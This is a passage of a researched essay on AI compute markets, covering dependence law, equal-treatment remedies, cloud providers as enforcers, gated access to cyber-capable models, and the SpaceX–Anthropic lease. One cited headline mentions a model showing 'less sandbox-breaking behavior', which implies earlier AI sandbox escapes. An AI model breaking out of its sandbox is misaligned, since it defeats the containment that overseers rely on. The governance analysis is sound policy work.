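| Germany: relative market power | The weaker firm has no sufficient and reasonable alternative, the imbalance of power is clear, and the stronger firm obstructed it unfairly or treated it differently without good reason | No |
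| France: abuse of economic dependence | The weaker firm has no equivalent alternative, the stronger firm abused that position, and the abuse could affect how competition works | No |

The Japanese rule comes closest to covering the worked example because it can protect a customer that became dependent only after choosing its supplier. The authority looks at how much of the firm's business depends on the other party and how easily the firm could switch. Many of the best-known cases involved large retailers that made suppliers accept returned goods or lend staff. In a case against an AI developer, the supplier would instead be the stronger party.

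German courts recognise that a business can become dependent on a supplier by adapting to it over many years. They generally give such a business time to adjust, but do not require the supplier to serve it indefinitely. A right to enough notice would remove a developer's gain from threatening a sudden cut-off, which was 7.5 in the earlier example, while leaving the developer free to choose its customers in the long run. Since 2021 the German rule has also protected large companies; previously it covered only small and medium-sized ones.

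France's requirement of an effect on competition would be the hardest for a small deployer to meet, because the deployer's failure might ruin its owners without changing the market. The French authority did apply the law to Apple in 2020, over how Apple treated independent resellers that sold almost only Apple products, but those resellers also competed with Apple's own shops.

Courts applying these laws must still decide how bad an alternative has to be to count as unreasonable. The locked-in deployer in the worked example has an outside option of 15, so it could leave and still make a profit, and a German judge might call that alternative reasonable. The deployer would have a much stronger claim if an immediate cut-off would close its business.

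### What competition authorities have said

Authorities in Asia have so far mostly described risks. The Korea Fair Trade Commission and the Japan Fair Trade Commission can both act against abuse of a superior bargaining position, and both have published reports on generative AI. In December 2024 the Korean commission warned that firms active at several levels of the supply chain might refuse to deal with rivals or tie their products together. In the first version of its report, issued in June 2025, the Japanese commission found a fast-growing market with new entrants and explained how restricting access to necessary inputs or bundling a model with an established product could break Japanese law.

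In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp's service for businesses, and Italy's competition authority ordered WhatsApp's owner, Meta, to suspend the terms while it pursued its own case. The chatbot companies had built products around a channel that Meta could close. But both cases concern Meta's alleged dominance as the owner of a messaging platform, so they are of little help in judging a developer that faces several strong competitors.

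The Commission has been less willing to impose duties in advance. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) notes that it decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services. That law prohibits certain very large platforms from favouring their own products. A deployer that wants similar protection against a model developer would have to bring a case under the general rules and wait for the result.

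### Separation, equal treatment and public supply

Narechania and Sitaraman think waiting for abuses is a mistake, and would treat cloud computing as a utility like electricity. One remedy is structural separation, which keeps a firm out of certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, because a railway with its own coal mine had a reason to give other mines worse service. A similar rule for AI would stop a company from renting out compute while selling models that compete with its customers' models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has also argued for separating the two businesses.

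In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) argues that antitrust authorities should make cloud providers unwind their stakes in AI developers. He fears that these ties weaken competition and would spread the losses if one firm failed.

Equal-treatment rules are a milder alternative that would let a company keep both businesses but require it to offer outsiders the same service and prices it gives itself. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest such rules for chips, clouds, data and models, usually with published prices, but consider them second best because a regulator has to detect unequal treatment. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) expects discrimination to take forms other than price. A developer can slow a rival's requests, limit how many it may send or hold back a feature. The essay also describes a pattern known as "open early, closed late",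 in which generous access encourages customers to build and the developer tightens the terms once they have.

Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a statute requiring model developers to treat customers equally. Developers could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with them, or use customers' data to copy those customers' products. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of the start-up programme Y Combinator were built around AI, and nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Wheeler call those three firms dominant, but because the firms compete with one another, a court might not find any of them dominant. A statute could remove the need to prove dominance by naming the service it covers.

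Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 2026 that AI could raise nearly every classic antitrust problem at once. In the passages Bologa quotes, she worries that a dominant cloud provider might favour its own AI products through lower prices, bundling or preferential access to compute. Her example does not cover customers who depend on a provider that isn't dominant. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reported that, while in office, she described open models as a way to remove a significant barrier for start-ups.

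Narechania and Sitaraman expect less from open models, because anyone who runs one still needs chips and usually a cloud provider. They cite Amazon's 2019 launch of a database service based on the open-source product MongoDB as an example of a cloud company turning other people's open work into a competing service.

They also recommend common interfaces, so that software written for one model or cloud could work with another. Telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers when moving to a competitor for much the same reason. If a common interface cut the deployer's cost of switching from 20 to 5, its outside option would rise to 30, and the equal-split price would fall from 67.5 to 60. Part of the switching cost would probably remain, since a common interface would not let the deployer take a fine-tuned model with it.

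Under a public option, the government would supply compute alongside private firms. Narechania and Sitaraman favour one for researchers and others whose aims differ from those of commercial developers, and they also suggest a cloud that universities and nonprofits would own together. They criticise plans for a National AI Research Resource in the United States for not making clear whether the government would run its own machines or rent them from the same large companies. Renting might make compute cheaper for researchers, but it would not give them an independent supplier.

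Public supply also creates a new dependence. Hale observed that transferring control of a factory from its owner to officials would move the power to constrain workers without increasing or reducing it. A researcher who relies on a government cloud would need protection from an official who dislikes the research, just as a deployer needs protection from a developer that wants to take over its market.

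### Who would set the price?

A duty to supply does little if the supplier can charge more than a buyer can afford. In Trinko, the US Supreme Court doubted that courts could set the terms of sharing. Requiring a developer to charge rivals the same price as its own business does not solve this problem, because the developer can comply and still leave a rival with almost nothing. Suppose it sells its model for 95 both to an outside deployer and to its own application business, and each earns 100 before paying for the model. The outside deployer keeps 5. The application business also records a profit of 5, but its payment of 95 stays inside the company. After spending 40 to serve the model to that business, the company keeps 60 of the 100.

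Separation would make the charge a real cost to both application businesses, but the developer could still charge both too much, so someone might still have to set a maximum. Hale wrote that a regulator of monopoly prices has to work out how much reward people need before they will take useful risks, how to treat investors who bought shares at prices that reflected expected monopoly profits, and how to divide shared costs among customers. He criticised Carver for dismissing regulators as politicians and offering them no help with these questions.

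Supporters of economic-dependence laws can reply that a judge need not find the right price, only decide whether a supplier has exploited a customer's inability to leave. That is easier but can still be difficult. Suppose that by the renewal date a shortage of compute has raised what the developer could earn elsewhere from 10 to 20. The equal-split price rises from 57.5 to 72.5. Of that increase, 5 would have occurred even if the deployer had remained free to switch, and the other 10 comes from lock-in. The judge would see only the total increase of 15, and a competently advised developer would attribute all of it to the shortage. Rules on notice periods or sudden changes of terms avoid most of this calculation.

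### Investment after compelled access

In the Bronner case, Francis Jacobs, an adviser to the Court of Justice, warned that easy access to a competitor's facilities would discourage firms from building their own. The Android Auto judgment partly meets this concern because it covers platforms built for outsiders, whose owners have already decided that sharing is worthwhile. But the law also affects that decision. If opening a model brings a permanent duty to supply, a developer may open it later, or only to customers it would be happy to keep. The rule could then reduce access to the models that deployers most want.

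Narechania and Sitaraman point to investment by customers. They cite economists who have modelled "kill zones", markets where venture capitalists will not fund new companies because they expect a platform to crush them. They also credit separation and equal-treatment rules with much of the growth of internet applications. The internet is a loose comparison, since telephone companies had built much of the early network under regulated monopoly, with fairly predictable returns, whereas AI data centres are speculative investments. But the internet does show that innovation can flourish on infrastructure whose owner is barred from choosing which companies succeed.

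The effect on suppliers depends heavily on the remedy. Having to give a customer six months' notice before cutting off access would cost a developer little if the customer kept paying. A duty to sell scarce compute at a regulated price could remove the profit that justified building the data centre, as in the earlier example of a price cap.

### Supplying customers who may be dangerous

A duty to supply might require a developer to serve a customer it distrusts. The Android Auto exception protects the platform's security, but a deployer whose users write malicious software could harm third parties without damaging the developer's systems. A safety regime that relied on restricting access would conflict with the duty unless the law also accepted harm to third parties as a ground for refusal.

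Narechania and Sitaraman allow limited exceptions to open access for such risks. They suggest that governments could make cloud providers or developers liable for what their customers do, which would push these companies to screen users. Governments could also license users at that level. Equal treatment would then mean the same checks for everyone. The vetting that cost the deployer 10 would be acceptable if the developer's own application business had to do it too, and suspect if only competitors did.

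That works for checks that a developer can write down in advance, but less well for a dangerous capability that the developer wants to give to a few dozen organisations. Two applicants may submit identical paperwork even though one is much less trustworthy. A regulator could ask the developer to publish its criteria and give reasons for each refusal, but would often know less about the risk than the developer.

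The choice of remedy also matters. If the remedy for a wrongful cut-off is compensation, a worried developer can stop supply at once and pay later if it was mistaken, but the deployer may go out of business before the money arrives. An order to resume supply during the dispute would save the deployer, though other people would bear the harm if the developer's suspicion was correct.

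## The case for using control over access as a safety tool

Supporters of using access control for safety would let a supplier cut off access first and settle the dispute afterwards. A court usually deals with harm that has already happened, and a regulator has to gather evidence before it can issue an order. A developer can close an account on the day it notices someone using its model to break into computers. It can also withdraw a model from everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the government's order in 2026.

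Suppose a supplier has 20 suspicious customers, one of whom is dangerous, and cannot tell which. Leaving the dangerous one connected during an investigation would do 480 of harm to others, while cutting off a harmless one would cost that customer 20. Cutting off all 20 is worthwhile because it prevents 480 of harm at a cost of 380, even though 19 of them did nothing wrong. A fund could fully compensate those 19, and society would still be 100 better off. If the dangerous customer could do only 100 of harm, cutting everyone off would be a mistake. The argument is therefore strongest when the harm is severe and irreversible.

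Suppliers may also refuse too few customers, because they earn money from dangerous customers while other people bear the harm. This gives governments a reason to require some refusals, not just allow them. Banks already have to check customers' identities and block illicit payments, and airlines have to check passengers' identities and turn some away.

### Why compute is easier to control than software

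Hardware is excludable, as explained earlier, and Sastry and colleagues give three more reasons why compute suits this role. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Officials can measure computing power, so a rule can apply only above a stated amount. A government can also reach most of the supply through a handful of companies, because only a few firms design the chips, fabricate them or make the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

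A rule based on the amount of compute will miss some dangerous work. Sastry and colleagues warn that a specialised model may be dangerous even if it needs little compute, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that amount halved every year, in three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the compute, and the rule would not apply. Lowering the threshold would cover that developer, but also many harmless users. Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone and use these controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

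### What a cloud provider can check

Cloud providers can see who is using large amounts of compute and can switch it off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed four roles for these providers in enforcing AI rules.

| Role | What the provider would do | What was technically possible in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Good protection against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts |
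| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and the compute they use | Providers already did this, partly for billing |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and what they say they are doing | Likely for identity, type of work and amount of compute, but not for the training data or safety tests used |
| Enforcer | Restrict or end access when a customer breaks the rules | Easy for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

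Suppose the law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size. A developer tells its cloud provider that it is training several small models, each below that size. The provider can compare that claim with how the developer is using the chips, and ask for an explanation if the developer appears to be training one large model. It could also refuse to start a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

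A cloud provider cannot confirm that a developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities, because that would require access to the developer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped that new techniques would let developers prove such things without revealing their secrets. Until such techniques exist, a provider is much better placed to enforce a reporting rule than a rule about how safe a model must be.

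### Which duties have become law

In the United States, most of these duties are still proposals. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers, relying partly on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked a year later. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A House bill from January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, would direct the department to require similar checks. A bill introduced that June would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but would not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

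Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that export controls did not cover cloud computing because the Commerce Department did not count it as an export, so Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to let the department regulate remote access, but Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal in mid-November.

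The department then used its existing power over the chips themselves. Since 19 November, the operator of an overseas data centre may need a licence if it starts using advanced chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders also agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, wants exported chips tagged so officials can tell which country they go to.

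These measures require suppliers to refuse some customers, mainly because of where those customers are based. An American developer could train a dangerous model carelessly without triggering any of them. Heim and colleagues had wanted cloud providers to also check domestic customers who used enough compute to train a frontier model.

### Gated access to Mythos and Astra

Developers have moved faster with their own models, using gated access, which means supplying a model or capability only to users the supplier has vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because, it said, the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). OpenAI offered its own cyber tools more widely, with stricter checks for the more powerful ones.

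Anthropic now sells two versions of one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the broadly available Fable 5.2 has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology than Mythos 5.2. Their standard prices are the same, so Anthropic uses its control over Mythos to impose conditions without charging more per use. A separate programme vets organisations for biology research.

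OpenAI restricts access to Astra in a similar way. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Users with ordinary access get a version that refuses more cyber requests, and approved users can have some of those refusals removed.

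The main rules come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and, for OpenAI's Daybreak programme, from OpenAI's own guide.

| Tier | Who can qualify | What it is for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
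| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users | The highest-risk testing | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, usually with Astra's standard safeguards still on | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Advanced authorised testing, with fewer refusals from Astra | OpenAI |

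Some criteria are easy to check. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, can show recent work and meets security requirements such as background checks. These conditions make fraud harder, but they also keep out a competent firm founded six months ago. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which leaves more room for judgement, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

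OpenAI said in September that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first and that Daybreak Blue users would follow. By the end of November, Blue users could get fewer refusals from the original Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval too.

Applicants Anthropic turns down can keep using its general models and reapply after seven days. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. That is much better than losing service, but it may not be enough for a firm whose competitors have Mythos. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and its published rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

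Deployers face the tightest limits. A security company with Anthropic's approval may use Mythos to prepare finished work for clients, or to build a defensive product in which customers never direct the model. It cannot yet get approval for a product that lets customers write their own prompts. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak access in customer-facing products, and refers companies that want to build such products to a separate partner programme.

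These gates may work only for a while, but they give defenders time to repair software before attackers get similar tools. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. A Mozilla engineer said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, but that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities, so there was still plenty to repair. His account came with Anthropic's launch and does not show how many attacks the early access prevented.

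### How the price of compute affects safety

A supplier can also influence safety without refusing anyone, by changing what it charges. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers competing to build a new AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (*x*) and safety (*y*), with these results:

performance: *p* = *B* × *x*^β

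safety: *s* = *A* × *y*^α ÷ *p*^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. In the main version of the model, *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of not causing one. The winner gets a fixed prize if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if somebody does.

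When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it, so they do less safety work and build weaker systems. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but weaker systems may be easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues found that, in a model with identical developers, a higher price improves safety only if the second effect outweighs the first.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price rise makes a developer halve the compute it uses for each purpose. If θ is 1.5, *s* rises from 4 to about 4.8, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 83%. If θ is 0.5, *s* falls to about 3.4 and the chance falls to 77%. The paper does not estimate θ for real systems, and there is little evidence on how compute affects safety. A cloud provider therefore cannot use the model to show that its price rise makes anyone safer.

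In the same model, a large enough discount for a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend heavily on safety. A smaller discount can intensify the race and make disaster more likely. Even favouring the more cautious developer does not reliably help unless it is much more cautious than its competitors. The result for very large discounts also depends on the prize being fixed, and may not hold if developers value a more powerful system for its own sake.

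Jensen and colleagues' model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Its developers know everything about each other, compute is their only input, and nobody can enter or leave the race. They tested their claims numerically at many points instead of proving them. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. That would use bargaining power more directly, like the vetting requirement in the earlier example, and would not depend on guessing θ.

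### More suppliers, more ways around a refusal

A refusal works only if the customer cannot get the same thing elsewhere. Suppose each supplier's checks independently catch 90% of dangerous applicants. With one supplier, such an applicant has a 10% chance of getting through. The chance rises to 27% if the applicant can try three suppliers, and to 65% with ten. A competition policy that creates more suppliers could therefore make every safety check easier to avoid.

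Governments can make all banks check their customers, even though there are far more banks than large cloud providers. They could give a new cloud provider or a public compute service the same duties as an established company. Suppliers would also have to combine some of their records, because a developer could split its work among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold, as Heim and colleagues warn.

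If suppliers shared lists of refused applicants, a dangerous customer couldn't just go to the next supplier. But a customer refused by mistake would also be shut out of the whole market, losing the alternatives that competition is supposed to provide. Suppliers could reduce this risk by sharing the evidence for each refusal and each making their own decision about the applicant.

Common rules for suppliers cannot stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded, and the rules do not cover suppliers in countries that have not adopted them. A government that wants both competition and control can encourage more suppliers of closed models and compute under common rules, but it has to decide separately which models are too dangerous to release openly.

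### When the gatekeeper is a rival

The checks that Heim and colleagues propose would apply only to customers with very large workloads. They expected this to keep the effect on competition small, but those customers are the most likely to compete with a cloud provider's own models. Google or Microsoft could infer when a competitor's next model is coming from records of how much compute the developer is using and whether it is training or serving a model. A provider that trains its own models would also have to police itself. Heim and colleagues say that rules should cover such internal use, but a company would probably be less willing to cut off its own training run than a rival's.

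Model developers have similar conflicts of interest. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI also decides which security companies may use its strongest tools. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, uses Mythos 5.2 and is available to enterprise customers who have not joined the verification programme. An outside company can apply to build a defensive product with similar limits, but it needs approval from Anthropic, which may be its competitor.

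Supporters of access controls reply that public rules can provide the accountability that private gatekeepers lack. The law could state the grounds for refusal and require suppliers to record every decision, so that an auditor could check whether competitors faced stricter conditions than other applicants. Heim and colleagues also separate checking from punishment, so a cloud provider could report a suspected violation and leave the final decision to a regulator. Sastry and colleagues discuss technical controls that would require several parties to approve a risky training run.

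A supplier could still act quickly by slowing or suspending suspicious work while an outside reviewer examined the evidence, much as a bank holds a payment. The reviewer would need a short deadline, because even a temporary suspension could ruin a deployer. A supplier that had to justify the suspension within days would also have less to gain from inventing a safety concern.

Audits would work best for decisions that suppliers make in large numbers. If a cloud provider approved 95% of ordinary customers but only 60% of several hundred competitors, an auditor would have good reason to investigate. The most dangerous capabilities may have only a few dozen applicants. If a developer refused 3 of 5 competitors and 10 of 30 other applicants, the difference could easily be chance. The auditor would then have to judge each refusal on its evidence, which requires experts with no stake in the market.

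## What investors and compute suppliers can demand

Investors and compute suppliers can influence a developer through the terms of a deal, without refusing it money or chips. A company that needs billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of chips will promise a lot to get them, including commitments about where it will train its models, which cloud providers may sell those models and who may see its accounts. Defenders of these deals call them ordinary commerce, because nobody commits that much money without asking for something in return. Critics answer that some of the promises let a company influence a competitor's decisions.

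### Three partnerships from the inside

Most of these contracts are secret. The best public account of them is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition agency that can order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Staff used the companies' answers and internal documents up to September 2024, and later public information. They had to withhold confidential details, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership contained a term, but not which one.

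Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, respectively. The investors received shares or rights to profits, and more than one also took a percentage of the developer's revenue. Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were reportedly capped at $92 billion. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights.

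Other rights affected how the developers ran their businesses. At least one investor could advise its partner's leaders, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model to its own customers before offering it on the investor's cloud, or keep a much better version for those customers.

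The developers also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one cloud provider had said publicly that separate teams negotiated them. Another provider noted that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money.

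The investors learned a great deal about companies they competed with. One saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. The developers also benefited, getting engineering help, chips designed around their models, access to the investors' business customers, and discounts sometimes much larger than those the cloud providers advertised.

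### What the FTC left undecided

FTC staff did not decide whether anyone had broken the law or whether the partnerships had harmed competition. To decide either question, they would have needed evidence from other companies, such as rival developers that had tried to rent compute. They also did not know whether other large customers had privately negotiated discounts that were just as good. If every large customer could get the same discount, it would be hard to argue that the investors were favouring their partners.

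FTC staff listed three matters to watch in partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers: access to compute and skilled workers, the cost of switching cloud providers, and the investors' access to sensitive information. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

Two of her fellow commissioners objected to the list. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, welcomed the description of the contracts but advised readers to skip the section on their implications or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He agreed that the agency should stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition. He did not dispute that the rights existed, but he thought a quick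 study of five companies could not support predictions about their effects on the industry.

### How the terms have changed

The sums have since grown much larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's figures for what Anthropic must pay each large cloud provider "regardless of actual usage". Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's stake from its public filings. OpenAI's figures come from accounts leaked to the press and summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

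| Partnership | Terms in the FTC study | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion invested; Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI may use other clouds for some work; close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion invested; at least $4 billion of cloud spending promised | Amazon owns an estimated mid-to-high-teens percentage; Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion |
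| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion invested; at least $3 billion of cloud spending promised | Google still owns shares; Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion |

Amazon and Google have little formal say over Anthropic. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, that its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Those shares generally gain votes only when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust elects most of the directors. Amazon made $16.8 billion before tax from its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, but it didn't have the votes to direct the company.

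Anthropic also needs its investors less than it used to. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised another $81.3 billion when it listed in November. With that much money, it can refuse an investor's terms, but getting working chips still takes time.

Anthropic also cannot easily replace Amazon and Google as sales channels. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud providers, about the same share as in 2025. Anthropic warned investors that the large cloud providers might favour their own models on price, placement or access to compute, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

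### How equity, cloud credit and exclusivity reinforce each other

When a developer must spend an investment on the investor's cloud, its engineers have to learn that cloud and adapt their software to it. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Switching to another provider would require similar work again.

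Suppose a developer could save 30 by moving to a cheaper cloud provider. It would move if its only cost were 20 for the technical work, or if its only cost were 15 owed to its old provider for compute it had promised to buy. If it faces both costs, it would spend 35 to save 30, so it stays. The old provider could then raise the price by almost 5 without losing the customer.

An exclusivity clause makes it even harder for a developer to leave its compute provider, because the developer can't first try a cheaper one with a small part of its work. Its engineers get no practice with other providers' systems, and those providers have no reason to build for a customer they can't serve.

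Owning shares in a developer gives an investor that supplies its compute some reason not to raise the price. If the investor owns 20% of the developer and charges it $5 more for compute, it loses $1 as a shareholder but still gains $4 overall. Owning shares also gives the investor a reason to keep funding the developer, but FTC staff noted that the developer may have to stay with the investor's cloud to receive that funding. A developer that hopes for another investment may therefore avoid a dispute over compute, even if its contract would let it leave.

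### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX depends much more on the right to stop supply. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. Anthropic's announcement on 6 May gave the size of the data centre but not the agreement's price, length or exit terms.

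Willison (2026) reproduced the terms from the document SpaceX filed before selling its shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. A week later Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as a contradiction, since three years of rent would come to $45 billion and six months to at most $7.5 billion.

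SpaceX's final prospectus largely reconciles the two accounts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that, under the lease terms in the prospectus, either side could give notice only after the first three months. Three months plus the 90-day notice period is about 180 days, so Musk had probably described the shortest time the lease could last, while the filing described the longest.

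The contract then grew. By late September Anthropic's draft filing showed a maximum of $84.5 billion, which Reuters reported and 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) repeated.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December |
| Total if the contract runs its full length | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
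| Earliest notice by either side | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

The maximum is now larger than Anthropic's commitment to either Amazon or Google, but much less certain. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, written just after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, describes the same exit terms. So neither side could have left by the end of the month, and the first agreement could not end before about April 2027. The longer lock-in makes sense for both companies, because each had more to lose from a sudden end once the contract had more than doubled.

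SpaceX has not published the agreements with its filings. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked why, SpaceX replied that its business did not substantially depend on them. It said that it could easily find other customers during a shortage and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Since then, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, has provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion.

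### What Anthropic could do in 90 days

Ninety days is too short to build a large data centre, so Anthropic would have to find existing capacity or use less. Moving work to Nvidia chips at another cloud provider would be easiest, because much of the software could stay the same. Anthropic could also move some models to the Amazon and Google chips it already uses. It could divide customers' requests among several sites more easily than the training of a new model, which needs thousands of closely connected chips.

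If that were not enough, Anthropic could limit usage, as it did when demand exceeded its forecast in early 2026, or postpone training. Andrew Moore, who once ran Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that the company would have contingency plans for three, six and 12 months and would be trying to use compute more efficiently. But Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large facility.

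When the rent was $1.25 billion a month, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in spare capacity, technical changes and slower service. If that cost has risen in line with the contract, it would now be roughly $7 billion to $12 billion. Neither range includes losses from customers who would leave for a competitor.

SpaceX would lose a similar amount if it could not find a new tenant quickly. Three months without one would cost it about $9.3 billion at the rent due from December. Another customer, the developer Reflection AI, pays SpaceX $150 million a month, according to Constantin (2026), *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. SpaceX would need about 20 more customers paying that much to replace Anthropic.

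On these rough figures, neither side could make the other accept terrible terms just by threatening to leave. However, SpaceX also sells a competing chatbot, Grok, which might attract some of the customers Anthropic could no longer serve if the contract ended. SpaceX admits it must balance its customers' needs against its own, including training the next version of Grok, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Any business Grok gained would make ending the contract cheaper for SpaceX than for a supplier with no AI products.

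Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed in May, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years. He worried less about the contract's wording than about Musk changing his mind.

### A safety term or a rival's threat?

Musk has claimed the right to take back SpaceX's compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The announcement did not mention this right, and Roytburg could not find out whether it was in the contract. When SpaceX described the contract in May, it mentioned only the 90-day notice.

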